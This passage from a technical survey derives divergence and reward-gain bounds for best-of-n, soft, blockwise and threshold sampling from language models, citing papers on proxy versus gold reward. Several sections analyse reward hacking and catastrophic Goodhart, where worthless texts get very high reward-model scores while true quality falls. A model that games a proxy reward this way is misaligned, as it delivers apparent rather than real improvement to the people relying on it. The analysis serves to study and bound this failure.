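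The individual estimates are noisy. At n = 64, about 64 winners in 65 need only one extra draw, and each gets an estimate of 4.16 nats. The remaining one gets an estimate of −59 or lower. The estimates are right on average, but the sample average takes thousands of winners to settle unless the user repeats the procedure many times for each winner.

With tied rewards, the expression log n + (n−1)·log F(y) is wrong, and its error is larger than that of the formula log n − (n−1)/n. F(y) is the top end of the winner's interval, so the expression uses the highest density in that interval. For the fair coin at n = 4, the expression averages 1.26 nats, while the formula gives 0.64 and the true value is 0.46. The exact distribution for tied rewards uses both ends of the interval, so the user needs to count both the extra responses that score lower than the winner and those that tie with it. If none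 tie, the two ends coincide and the continuous expression applies.

When a prompt has only a few reward levels, it is simpler to score one large pool of N reference responses, take the share at each level as its probability, and calculate the exact divergence from those shares. The main risk is that the pool is too small for n. If all N responses have different rewards, the calculation treats them as equally likely outcomes, so the calculated divergence can't exceed log N. With a pool of 100 and n = 1,000, the result would be 4.6 nats even if the true value were 5.9.

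A pool can also miss a rare top level. In the five-outcome example, nine in ten pools of 1,000 samples don't contain the best outcome. Such a pool gives a calculated divergence of 1.39 nats at n = 10,000, while the true value is 5.67. Missing the top level makes the estimate too low, whereas the average of dₙ is on the high side when its input probabilities are correct or too low.

A pool of 10n samples avoids most of the trouble. If all rewards are distinct, the calculated divergence is about 0.0004 nats below the formula's value. Any reward level that the pool is more likely than not to miss would appear in fewer than one in ten batches of n.

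## Bounding other divergences and the reward that can be gained

Because the KL divergence is an average, a large increase in the probability of a rare response can leave it almost unchanged. It also doesn't directly show how often a harmful response will appear or how much selection can raise the reward. Ranks give bounds on these quantities too, because they describe the whole distribution of the probability ratio, not just its average logarithm.

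### The same proof with other functions

An *f-divergence* measures how far the ratio πₙ(y)/π(y) strays from 1, using a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(πₙ ‖ π) = Σ π(y) · f( πₙ(y)/π(y) ).

Choosing f(x) = x·log x gives the KL divergence. The averaging proof by Beirami and colleagues uses no property of x·log x except convexity, so it works for every f and gives

D_f(πₙ ‖ π) ≤ ∫₀¹ f(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du,

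with equality when rewards never tie. Mroueh reaches the same integral through the data processing inequality and evaluates it for several choices of f.

The *chi-squared divergence* uses f(x) = (x−1)², so it is the mean squared distance of the ratio from 1. Expanding the square gives

∫₀¹ (n²·u²ⁿ⁻² − 2n·uⁿ⁻¹ + 1) du = n²/(2n−1) − 2 + 1 = (n−1)²/(2n−1).

At n = 16 this is 225/31, or about 7.26. For large n it is about n/2, whereas the KL divergence grows only like log n.

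*Total variation* uses half the absolute value of x − 1. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event. The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ crosses 1 at the rank u* = n^(−1/(n−1)). The areas between the factor and 1 on the two sides of u* are equal, because the factor averages 1, so half the total area is the area on the left:

∫₀^u* (1 − n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = u* − u*ⁿ = (1 − 1/n) · n^(−1/(n−1)).

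The last step uses n·u*ⁿ⁻¹ = 1. For n = 16, u* is 0.831 and the total variation is 0.78. This is the difference between the share of winners that rank above 0.831 (95%) and the share of ordinary responses that do (17%).

| Measure | f(x) | Upper bound | At n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(πₙ ‖ π) | x·log x | log n − (n−1)/n | 1.84 |
| Chi-squared | (x−1)² | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 7.26 |
| Total variation | half of abs(x−1) | (1 − 1/n)·n^(−1/(n−1)) | 0.78 |
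| Squared Hellinger distance | (1−√x)² | 2(√n−1)²/(n+1) | 1.06 |
| KL(π ‖ πₙ) | −log x | n − 1 − log n | 12.2 |

The scales differ because total variation can't exceed 1 and the squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 2, while the other three have no upper limit. The reverse-order KL divergence in the last row is large because it averages over ordinary responses. Half of these have a rank below 0.5, where best-of-16 sampling divides the probability density by at least 2,000. Mroueh calls this divergence "forward KL", but other authors use that label for the opposite order, so it is safest to check the definition.

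The *Rényi divergence* of order α is a related family:

D_α(πₙ ‖ π) = (1/(α−1)) · log Σ π(y) · ( πₙ(y)/π(y) )^α.

A higher order gives more weight to large ratios. The integral of (n·uⁿ⁻¹)^α is n^α/(α(n−1)+1), so Mroueh's bound is

D_α(πₙ ‖ π) ≤ (1/(α−1)) · log( n^α / (α(n−1)+1) ).

For n = 16, the bound is 1.51 nats at α = 1/2, 2.11 at α = 2 and 2.52 at α = 10. It approaches the KL value of 1.84 as α approaches 1, and log 16, or 2.77, as α goes to infinity. The infinite-order divergence is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, so this last limit is equivalent to the rule that best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times as likely. Without ties, the average log ratio under best-of-n sampling is within 1 nat of this maximum, but other policies can have a small average and a very large maximum.

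### Rare bad outputs

Suppose a share q of the reference policy's responses to a prompt have some bad property, such as revealing a password. Best-of-n sampling can return such a response only if at least one of the n draws is bad. All n draws are good with probability (1−q)ⁿ, so

probability of returning a bad response ≤ 1 − (1−q)ⁿ ≤ nq.

This is the most direct guarantee for best-of-n sampling. It holds regardless of how often rewards tie, how wrong the reward function is, or which rule picks among the candidates. The probability of returning a bad response equals the first bound when the reward function ranks every bad response above every good one, and falls to qⁿ when it ranks every bad response below every good one.

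With q = 0.000001 and n = 64, the probability is at most 0.0064%, or one response in about 15,600. The KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. The earlier lower bound on the divergence of a policy with a given pass rate also applies to bad responses. At 3.17 nats, the log n formula's value at n = 64, that bound allows bad responses a probability as high as 0.27. A policy from reinforcement learning could therefore have the same divergence as best-of-64 sampling and give a bad response to a quarter of its users. For rare bad outputs, n or the largest probability ratio is more informative than the KL divergence.

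The guarantee is useful only when q is well below 1/n. If 1% of ordinary responses are bad, best-of-64 sampling might return a bad one 47% of the time. Estimating a small q also takes many samples. If N independent responses include no bad ones, then q is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, and the probability that best-of-64 returns a bad response is below about 192/N. Getting this bound below 0.001 takes about 192,000 responses with no bad ones. They can come from different random prompts, because 1 − (1−q)ⁿ is concave in q, so using the average q across prompts gives a valid bound on the average probability.

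The event bound also implies that the f-divergences in the table are upper bounds for any rule that chooses among n independent draws. If the responses are sorted by how much the rule raises their probability, the top share q of the reference distribution can receive at most 1 − (1−q)ⁿ of the new probability. Best-of-n sampling without ties reaches this limit for every q, so no rule can concentrate probability more. By a theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, a less concentrated policy cannot have a higher f-divergence, whichever convex function f is used.

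### How much reward a given divergence permits

To turn a divergence into a limit on reward, we need to know how common extreme rewards are. Let m be the mean reward under the reference policy. The reward is *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ if

log E[ exp(λ(r − m)) ] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real number λ,

where E is the average over the reference policy's responses. A normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. A reward confined to an interval of width b satisfies it with σ = b/2, so for a pass-or-fail reward worth 0 or 1 we can always use σ = 1/2.

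Write π′ for any new policy, and call the increase in mean reward the gain. Mroueh shows that

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · KL(π′ ‖ π) ).

For the proof, multiply each response's reference probability by exp(λ(r − m)), with λ positive, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The divergence of π′ from this reweighted policy is

KL(π′ ‖ π) − λ · gain + log E[ exp(λ(r − m)) ].

It can't be negative, and the last term is at most λ²σ²/2. Rearranging and dividing by λ gives gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2·KL).

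For best-of-n sampling, the log n formula is an upper bound on the divergence, so

gain ≤ σ · √( 2·(log n − (n−1)/n) ).

At n = 64 this bound is σ·√6.35, or 2.52σ. The standard bound for the largest of n sub-Gaussian variables, σ·√(2·log n), gives 2.88σ. If rewards are normal, best-of-64 sampling gains 2.34σ on average. The optimal policy under a KL penalty meets the first bound exactly for normal rewards, so it gains 2.52σ at the same divergence. Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can exceed that bound while the reference policy's rewards stay sub-Gaussian with the same scale.

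Doubling the limit on the gain requires four times the divergence. Raising it from 2.52σ to 5.04σ would take 12.7 nats, or about 890,000 candidates by the formula.

If the formula overstates the divergence, it also overstates the possible gain. For a pass-or-fail reward with a pass rate of 0.5, the formula limits the gain at n = 64 to 1.26, although the pass rate can't rise by more than 0.5. The true divergence of 0.69 nats gives a limit of 0.59.

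The gain can be larger when the reward has a heavier tail. Mroueh also covers *sub-gamma* rewards, whose upper tail may fall as slowly as an exponential distribution's, and adds a term c·KL to the limit, where c is a second scale. An exponential reward with mean 1 has σ = 1 and c = 1. Best-of-64 sampling gains 3.74 on it, above the sub-Gaussian limit of 2.52 but below the sub-gamma limit of 5.69.

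### A sharper limit when the winners vary little

The square-root bound uses only the spread of rewards under the reference policy. Mroueh's Rényi version also uses their spread under the new policy. If the rewards are sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the reference policy and σ′ under the new one, then for every α between 0 and 1,

gain ≤ √( 2 · ( (1−α)·σ′² + α·σ² ) · D_α(π′ ‖ π)/α ).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the original bound. As α approaches 0, it becomes σ′·√(2·KL(π ‖ π′)), which uses the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. Smaller values of α help when σ′ is well below σ, since they give more weight to σ′.

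Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, so that σ is 0.289. The winners of best-of-64 sampling cluster near 1, and their scale σ′ is at most 0.062. The KL bound limits the gain to 0.73, and the Rényi bound at α = 0.05 limits it to 0.63. The actual gain is 0.48. With normal rewards, the Rényi bound does not improve on the KL bound. The best of 64 normal rewards has a smaller standard deviation than a single one, but its far upper tail falls no faster, so σ′ is no smaller than σ.

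### From proxy reward to gold reward

The gain discussed so far is in the reward used to select the responses. This is usually a *proxy reward*, such as a reward model's score, which stands in for the *gold reward*, a measure of what people really want. If the error is the difference between the two rewards, the gold gain differs from the proxy gain by the change in the average error. How far the two gains can differ therefore depends on how large the errors can be.

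Mroueh assumes that no response has an error above ε in either direction. The average error can then change by at most 2ε times the total variation. At n = 64 the total variation is at most 0.92, so

gold gain ≤ 2.52σ + 1.84ε.

The same reasoning shows that the gold gain is at least the proxy gain minus 1.84ε. With normal proxy rewards and ε = σ/2, best-of-64 sampling improves the gold reward by at least 1.42σ. The penalty never exceeds 2ε, so under this assumption the gold reward must eventually rise if the proxy reward keeps growing.

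For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, Mroueh assumes that the proxy overestimates the gold reward more and more as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and obtains a limit of the form σ·√(2·KL) minus δ times a KL divergence. This resembles the rise and fall of gold reward in experiments, but most of the result follows directly from the assumption. The two divergences are also for different policies, with the one under the square root for the policy that optimises the proxy and the one multiplied by δ for the policy that optimises the gold reward.

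A uniform limit on the error is hard to justify for a reward model, because training makes errors small on average and not on every possible text. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only that the mean squared error over the reference policy's responses is ε². The chi-squared divergence then becomes the relevant one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can change by at most ε times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which gives

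gold gain ≥ proxy gain − ε · (n−1)/√(2n−1).

The penalty now grows roughly like √(n/2), much faster than the proxy gain. With normal proxy rewards and ε = 0.1σ, the guaranteed gold gain is 1.79σ at n = 64 and 1.01σ at n = 1,000. At n = 10,000, no gain is guaranteed. This is a worst case, but for each n some gold reward attains it, with errors concentrated on the highest-ranked responses.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling can get worse once n passes a threshold. They also show that, for any selection method, there are cases in which it falls short of a comparison policy with high gold reward by at least (ε/4)·√C, where C is 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n can match the best possible guarantee, but only if no response is too many times more likely under the comparison policy than under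 the reference policy. Their alternative method penalises the chi-squared divergence and doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows.

With gold labels for a sample of responses, one can replace these inequalities with an exact calculation. Let Q(u) be the mean gold reward of responses with proxy rank u. Since the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the mean gold reward under best-of-n sampling is

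∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) bases its analysis of reward hacking on this identity. It estimates Q by ranking responses within each prompt and averaging over prompts. Suppose the gold reward equals the rank for the bottom 99% of responses, but the top 1% are worthless texts that the reward model scores too highly. The mean gold reward is then 0.49 for a single draw, 0.81 at n = 10, 0.51 at n = 64 and 0.13 at n = 200. The log n formula gives the same divergence at each n as it would for a perfect reward model.

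### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a small KL divergence may not limit the proxy reward. A reward is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. For any such reward with a finite mean, they construct policies that have both arbitrarily high mean reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

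Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities on either side. Suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. With t = 10,000 and c = 10, the probability of exceeding the threshold rises from 10⁻¹² to 0.001. Responses above the threshold average 15,000, so the mean reward rises by about 15. The divergence is

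0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log 0.999,

or about 0.02 nats. A sub-Gaussian reward with σ = 0.87 could gain at most 0.17 at that divergence. Raising t further keeps the gain near 15 while the divergence goes to zero, and a larger c makes the gain as large as desired.

A heavy-tailed reward violates the sub-Gaussian condition because E[exp(λ(r − m))] is infinite for every positive λ, so the inequality in the proof gives no finite limit on the gain. The sub-gamma version fails for the same reason. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian, however, the square-root bound still applies to it. A policy at 0.02 nats can then improve the gold reward by at most 0.2 of its scale, even if the proxy reward is very high. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of a very high proxy reward and no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart".

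A language model with a maximum response length can't strictly have heavy-tailed rewards, because it has finitely many possible responses, so there is a highest reward. The square-root bound then holds with some finite σ. But if a rare response scores ten million, σ may be so large that the bound is useless. Kwa and colleagues count such a reward as effectively heavy-tailed.

Best-of-n sampling isn't one of these policies. The construction above makes the responses beyond the threshold a billion times more likely, while best-of-n sampling can make them at most n times more likely. Returning them with probability 0.001 would take about a billion candidates and a divergence of 19.7 nats. On the same reward, best-of-64 sampling gains 3.9 at a divergence of 3.17 nats. Without ties, the divergence is at least 0.19 nats for any n above 1, so it can't approach zero. The gain is also finite for each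 n, because the mean of a non-negative reward can't rise by more than a factor of n.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a stronger limit for *sub-Weibull* rewards, which exceed x with probability at most exp(−x^θ), up to constants. These rewards are sub-Gaussian when θ = 2 and can be heavy-tailed when θ is below 1. For sub-Weibull rewards, the gain from best-of-n sampling grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-n sampling avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for such rewards. The power-law reward in the example isn't sub-Weibull for any θ, and its gain grows faster, like the cube root of n.

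A limit on the proxy reward doesn't guarantee a gain in gold reward. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that accepts only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold. If the error is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean gold reward of accepted responses falls back to its original level as the threshold rises. The same happens to best-of-n sampling as n grows, because the selected response's mean gold reward is a weighted average of those means over all thresholds, and the weights shift towards the highest thresholds. Best-of-n sampling can therefore end up with no gold improvement, although its divergence keeps growing with n rather than being near zero.

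The shape of the proxy's tail matters less to best-of-n sampling than to reinforcement learning, since only the order of the rewards affects selection. Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to powers of up to 10 and keeping the signs. They used a stronger reward model's scores as the gold reward. Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, but it was much more stable with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. Best-of-n sampling would choose the same responses before and after the transformation, so its gold reward wouldn't change.

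The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. They scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best scored about 1.9 points above the average response, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13 nats. Best-of-n sampling would in practice never return it, since the probability of doing so is at most n·e⁻¹³⁴⁰.

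Light tails alone don't guarantee that the gold reward keeps rising, however. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Even if both groups have normal scores, the incorrect answers can win for large n if their scores vary more. Kwa and colleagues give a similar example, in which the gold reward is standard normal and the proxy has a normal error with variance 4, but only on responses whose gold reward lies between −1 and 1. At very high thresholds, nearly all accepted responses come from that middle range. Their mean gold reward should approach 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because within that range a higher gold reward makes a very high proxy reward much more likely. With either value, the gold reward stops growing while the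 proxy reward rises without limit.

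## Bounding soft, blockwise and threshold versions

The log n formula bounds the divergence of any procedure that draws n complete responses and returns one of them. It therefore covers soft best-of-n sampling, which picks one of the n candidates at random but favours the better ones, although much tighter upper bounds are often available. Blockwise sampling makes many selections within one response, and its divergence can be many times the formula's value. Threshold sampling keeps drawing until a response is good enough, so there is no fixed n to put into the formula.

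### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) defines a procedure that draws n candidates with rewards r₁ to rₙ and returns candidate i with probability

λᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / ( exp(βr₁) + … + exp(βrₙ) ).

These probabilities are the candidates' *weights*. Suppose four candidates have rewards 2, 1, 0 and 0, and β is log 2, or about 0.69. Each extra point of reward then doubles a candidate's weight, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. At β = 0 all candidates have the same weight and the procedure reproduces the reference policy. As β grows, the procedure approaches ordinary best-of-n sampling. Unlike ordinary best-of-n sampling, the procedure depends on the scale of the rewards, and doubling them all has the same effect as doubling β.

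If β stays fixed while n grows, the soft policy approaches

π_β(y) = π(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight 1/β. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues prove that KL(π_β ‖ soft policy) is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. With β = 2 and n = 16 the bound is 0.09 nats, but with β = 10 it takes about 55,000 candidates to get the bound down to 0.1. These figures measure how far the soft policy is from its own limit. To find out how far it is from the reference policy, we need other bounds.

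### Bounds from the range of rewards

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give a bound that needs only n, β and the range of the rewards. They state it for rewards between 0 and 1. For rewards between 0 and R it becomes

KL(soft policy ‖ π) ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−βR)) ).

This holds because a candidate with the highest possible reward outscores every other candidate by at most R, so each of the others has at least exp(−βR) times its weight. Its probability of being selected is therefore at most 1/(1 + (n−1)·exp(−βR)). Uniform selection would give it a probability of 1/n, so soft selection can multiply the probability of any response by at most n/(1 + (n−1)·exp(−βR)). The KL divergence is an average of log probability ratios, so it can't exceed the logarithm of this factor.

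For n = 16 and βR = 2, the factor is 16/(1 + 15·0.135), or 5.28, so the bound is 1.66 nats, compared with 1.84 from log n − (n−1)/n. As β grows, the bound rises toward log n, which is 2.77 nats here. Aminian and colleagues point out that this limit is looser than log n − (n−1)/n. At n = 16, their bound is lower than that formula only when βR is below about 2.27.

The range gives a better bound through a result by Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*. They prove that, for every n, the soft policy is at most as far from the reference policy as π_β is:

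KL(soft policy ‖ π) ≤ KL(π_β ‖ π).

The right-hand side is the *limiting divergence*, the value that the soft policy approaches as n grows. The proof compares two ratios to the reference policy π: w = π_β(y)/π(y), and the soft policy's ratio, h(w). As w rises, h(w) rises less than proportionally, because a candidate with a large w also increases the total that its weight is divided by. Both ratios average 1 over the reference policy, so they are equal at some value c, and h(w) always lies between w and c. The soft policy therefore pulls every ratio towards c without changing the average, which cannot raise the average of a convex function such as t·log t. The same argument works for every f-divergence.

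Phan and colleagues also show that the limiting divergence grows with β at a rate of β times the variance of the reward under π_β. The variance of a quantity confined to an interval of width R is at most R²/4. Integrating from 0 to β then gives

KL(soft policy ‖ π) ≤ (βR)²/8.

For βR = 2 this is 0.5 nats, less than a third of 1.66. With fewer than about 3,000 candidates, at least one of this bound and the log n formula is always lower than the bound from Aminian and colleagues. Their bound is still useful for rare bad outputs because it limits the largest probability ratio. In the example, soft selection makes no response more than 5.28 times as likely, while ordinary best-of-16 sampling can make one up to 16 times as likely.

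Even 0.5 nats may be too high, because the range of rewards doesn't show how often high rewards occur. Aminian and colleagues assume that rewards under the reference policy are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The limiting divergence at β = 2 is then 0.15 nats.

### An estimate from the weights

A user who has the candidates' rewards can do better by computing their weights. Phan and colleagues study the estimator

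D̂ = log n − H(λ), where H(λ) = −Σ λᵢ·log λᵢ.

H(λ) is the entropy of the weights. When the weights are all equal, the entropy is at its maximum, log n, and the estimator is zero. For the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.213 nats and D̂ is 1.386 − 1.213 = 0.173. Averaging D̂ over many batches gives an upper bound on the divergence of the soft policy.

The proof applies the data processing inequality to two procedures that each draw a batch of n responses from the reference policy π and then choose a position in it. The first procedure chooses the position with the soft weights, and the second chooses it uniformly. The batches have the same distribution in both cases, so by the chain rule the divergence of the first procedure from the second is the average divergence of the weights from the uniform distribution, which is the mean of D̂. The response at the chosen position follows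 the soft policy under the first procedure and π under the second. Keeping only that response can't increase the divergence, so the mean of D̂ is at least KL(soft policy ‖ π).

The mean of D̂ can exceed the limiting divergence, but by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. To prove this, Phan and colleagues take n times the weight of the first candidate, which averages 1, and multiply the probability of each batch by it. The result is a new distribution over batches, and its divergence from the original one equals the mean of D̂. The chain rule splits that divergence into two parts:

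- The change in the first candidate, given the others, contributes at most the limiting divergence. The reason is the one given above, since dividing by the total weight pulls the ratio w towards a fixed value.
- The change in the other n−1 candidates contributes at most log(2n/(n+1)). This comes from a bound of 2n/(n+1) on the mean square of their probability ratio, together with Jensen's inequality.

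The quantity log(2n/(n+1)) is always below log 2. For n = 16 it is 0.63.

The true excess seems to be much smaller. Phan and colleagues searched for bad cases, and the largest excess they found was about 0.142 nats, in an example where the target distribution matched a component that made up only 1% of the reference distribution. A search over a million random pairs of distributions found nothing substantially larger. Phan and colleagues suggest that the best possible constant may be near 0.15.

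For a fair coin with rewards 0 and 1, n = 16 and β = 2, the values are:

| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| True divergence of the soft policy | 0.306 |
| Mean of D̂ | 0.324 |
| Limiting divergence | 0.328 |
| (βR)²/8 | 0.500 |
| log( n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−βR)) ) | 1.66 |
| Log n formula | 1.84 |

### A lower bound and the experiments

A companion estimator bounds the divergence from below. For a response y that the soft procedure has returned, it draws M groups of n−1 fresh responses from the reference policy and computes the weight y would have if added to each group. It then averages the weights, multiplies by n and takes the logarithm. On average over returned responses, the result is at most the true divergence.

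This works because y's probability under the soft policy, divided by its probability under the reference policy, is exactly n times y's average weight among fresh competitors. The M groups give an unbiased estimate of this ratio, but the logarithm of the estimate is biased downwards for small M, as with estimated ranks. Phan and colleagues replace a negative average with zero, since a divergence cannot be negative. This can raise the estimate's mean, so the guarantee covers only the average before the replacement.

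The lower bound requires more responses to estimate. With n = 16 and M = 1, each value takes 31 responses, compared with 16 for D̂. In tests with equal budgets, the lower estimator varied much more than the upper one, and M = 1 was usually the best choice because it left more of the budget for returned responses. In one test with 1,000 outcomes and n = 64, the true divergence was about 1.895 nats, the mean of D̂ was 1.969, and the limiting divergence was 1.994.

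Phan and colleagues used only eight outcomes in the main experiment so that they could compute the soft policy exactly by enumerating the possible batches. They kept the reference policy fixed and tried four sets of rewards between 0 and 1, ranging from one that gave the most likely outcomes the highest rewards to one that gave the rarest outcomes the highest rewards. They varied n and β and estimated the mean of D̂ from 50,000 batches per setting.

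The divergence was much larger when rare outcomes had high rewards, and the mean of D̂ followed it closely in every case. The bound from Aminian and colleagues was the same for all four sets of rewards because it depends only on n and βR. With β = 12 it approached 12 nats as n grew, even when the best outcomes were already common and the limiting divergence was small. The comparison is a little unfair to simple bounds because it omits the log n formula, which is almost 1 nat lower than the Aminian bound when β is large.

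Users need far fewer than 50,000 batches. In further tests on 1,000 outcomes, an average over 16 batches was usually a reliable upper bound, and an average over 64 was very close to the true mean.

### From soft to hard selection

As β goes to infinity, the weights of all but the top-scoring candidates vanish. If k candidates tie for the top reward, each gets weight 1/k, and the estimator becomes

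D̂ = log(n/k).

Its mean is an upper bound on the divergence of ordinary best-of-n sampling, provided the procedure picks among tied candidates without regard to content. It needs nothing but a count of the ties in each batch. For a fair coin it gives:

| n | True divergence | Mean of log(n/k) | Log n formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.678 | 0.636 |
| 6 | 0.613 | 0.754 | 0.958 |
| 64 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 3.17 |

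For n = 4, the mean estimate is an average over the possible numbers of heads, weighted by their probabilities. One head gives log 4 with probability 4/16, two give log 2 with probability 6/16, and three give log(4/3) with probability 4/16. If all four flips agree, every candidate ties for the top and the estimate is zero. The mean is 0.678 nats, which is higher than the 0.636 nats given by log n − (n−1)/n.

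Without ties, k is always 1 and the estimate is log n, which is too high by (n−1)/n. The estimate is lower than the formula log n − (n−1)/n only when the average of log k exceeds (n−1)/n. For large n, this requires the geometric mean of k to be above e, or about 2.7. The estimate and the formula are both upper bounds, so a user can compute both and report the smaller. The comparison should use the mean of log(n/k) over many batches, because the proof doesn't cover capping each batch's value at the formula and then averaging.

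The count works well for pass-or-fail rewards. With a pass rate of 0.2 and n = 64, the mean of log(n/k) is 1.64 nats. The true value is 1.61, and the log n formula gives 3.17. The estimator dₙ, which takes the probability of the winning reward level as input, is usually closer still, but estimating that probability takes extra samples.

The lower estimator no longer works under hard selection, because its mean is minus infinity. If each of the M fresh groups contains a response better than y, then y has weight zero in all of them and the logarithm is minus infinity. This happens with positive probability for every M.

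### Selecting block by block

Ordinary best-of-n sampling can't show the user anything until all n responses are complete. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shortens the wait by selecting one block at a time. The model writes n continuations of B tokens each, and the decoder keeps the one that scores best, then repeats from there until the response ends. The scores come from a *value function*, a network trained to predict the reward the finished response would receive if the reference policy wrote the rest. In the paper's experiments, blockwise selection reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n sampling with up to ten times fewer candidates.

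Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL(blockwise policy ‖ π) ≤ (expected number of blocks) · ( log n − (n−1)/n ).

By the chain rule, the divergence for the whole response is the sum of the divergences for its blocks, each conditional on the text before it. Given that text, choosing a block is ordinary best-of-n sampling from the reference policy's continuations, so each block contributes at most log n − (n−1)/n. Blocks after the end of the response contribute nothing. The proof doesn't depend on how good the scorer is.

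With n = 4 and eight blocks, the bound is 8 · 0.636, or 5.1 nats. By the log n formula, ordinary best-of-n sampling would need about 440 complete responses to reach that divergence, whereas the blockwise decoder generates only about four responses' worth of tokens. Each selection can make its block up to four times as likely, so eight selections can make a complete response up to 4⁸, or 65,536, times as likely. Blockwise sampling therefore loses the guarantee that a rare bad response becomes at most n times as likely.

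Eight coin flips, with the share of heads as the reward, illustrate the trade-off between reward and divergence. If the procedure flips each coin four times and keeps heads whenever it appears, the average reward is 0.94 and the divergence is eight times the single-coin value, or 3.7 nats. If it instead generates four complete sequences of eight flips and keeps the best, it still uses 32 flips, but the average reward is only 0.68 and the divergence is below 0.64 nats. Choosing flip by flip gives a higher reward because the heads don't all have to turn up by chance in the same sequence.

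Verdun and colleagues study such additive rewards, with independent symbols in place of tokens. They show that, for the exact optimal policy under a KL penalty, reweighting each symbol separately gives the same distribution over sequences as reweighting the whole sequence, once the temperature is adjusted for the sequence's length. The two approaches differ only when a procedure uses a limited number of samples.

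The number of blocks has to come from responses that the blockwise decoder returned, which will be longer than ordinary ones if the reward favours long answers. Each response's block count also has to be rounded up before averaging. Suppose B is 32 and half the responses have 20 tokens and half have 100. They take one block and four blocks, so the average is 2.5 and the bound at n = 4 is 1.59 nats. Using the average length of 60 tokens instead would give two blocks and 1.27 nats, which is too low for a valid bound.

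Short blocks can make the bound very large. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) selects blocks to balance several rewards. With 16-token blocks, it reports bounds of 2.87 nats for n = 2, 9.43 for n = 4, 18.1 for n = 8 and 27.7 for n = 16. Dividing each bound by log n − (n−1)/n gives an average of about 15 blocks per response. By the same formula, ordinary best-of-n sampling would need about 3 trillion candidates to reach 27.7 nats.

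The true divergence may be well below such figures, because samples of a short block are often identical. In the extreme case, each block is a single token. If the reference policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, selection at n = 4 adds 0.10 nats when the scorer rates the common token higher and 0.22 when it rates the rare one higher, against a bound of 0.64.

A user can account for this by estimating each block's contribution separately, either as dₙ evaluated at the probability of the chosen block or as log(n/k), where k is the number of candidate blocks that tie for the top score. By the chain rule, summing either estimate over the blocks of each response and averaging the sums over many responses gives an upper bound on the divergence.

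### Sampling until a threshold is met

Threshold sampling draws responses one at a time and returns the first whose reward reaches a chosen level. Beirami and colleagues call it "rewind-and-repeat". If a single draw from the reference policy is acceptable with probability w, the procedure takes 1/w draws on average. Every acceptable response becomes exactly 1/w times as likely. As in the OpenAI post's example of sampling until a response falls in a chosen subset, the divergence is

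KL(threshold policy ‖ π) = log(1/w).

This is an equality, and it holds even with ties or point masses. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) derives the same relation for any yes-or-no constraint on the output. The result measures divergence from the model that supplied the draws. If a developer first trains the model to produce acceptable responses more often, w rises and log(1/w) falls, but the final policy isn't necessarily closer to the original model.

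With w = 1/64, threshold sampling takes 64 draws on average and has a divergence of log 64, or 4.16 nats. Best-of-64 sampling without ties has a divergence of 3.17 nats for the same average number of draws.

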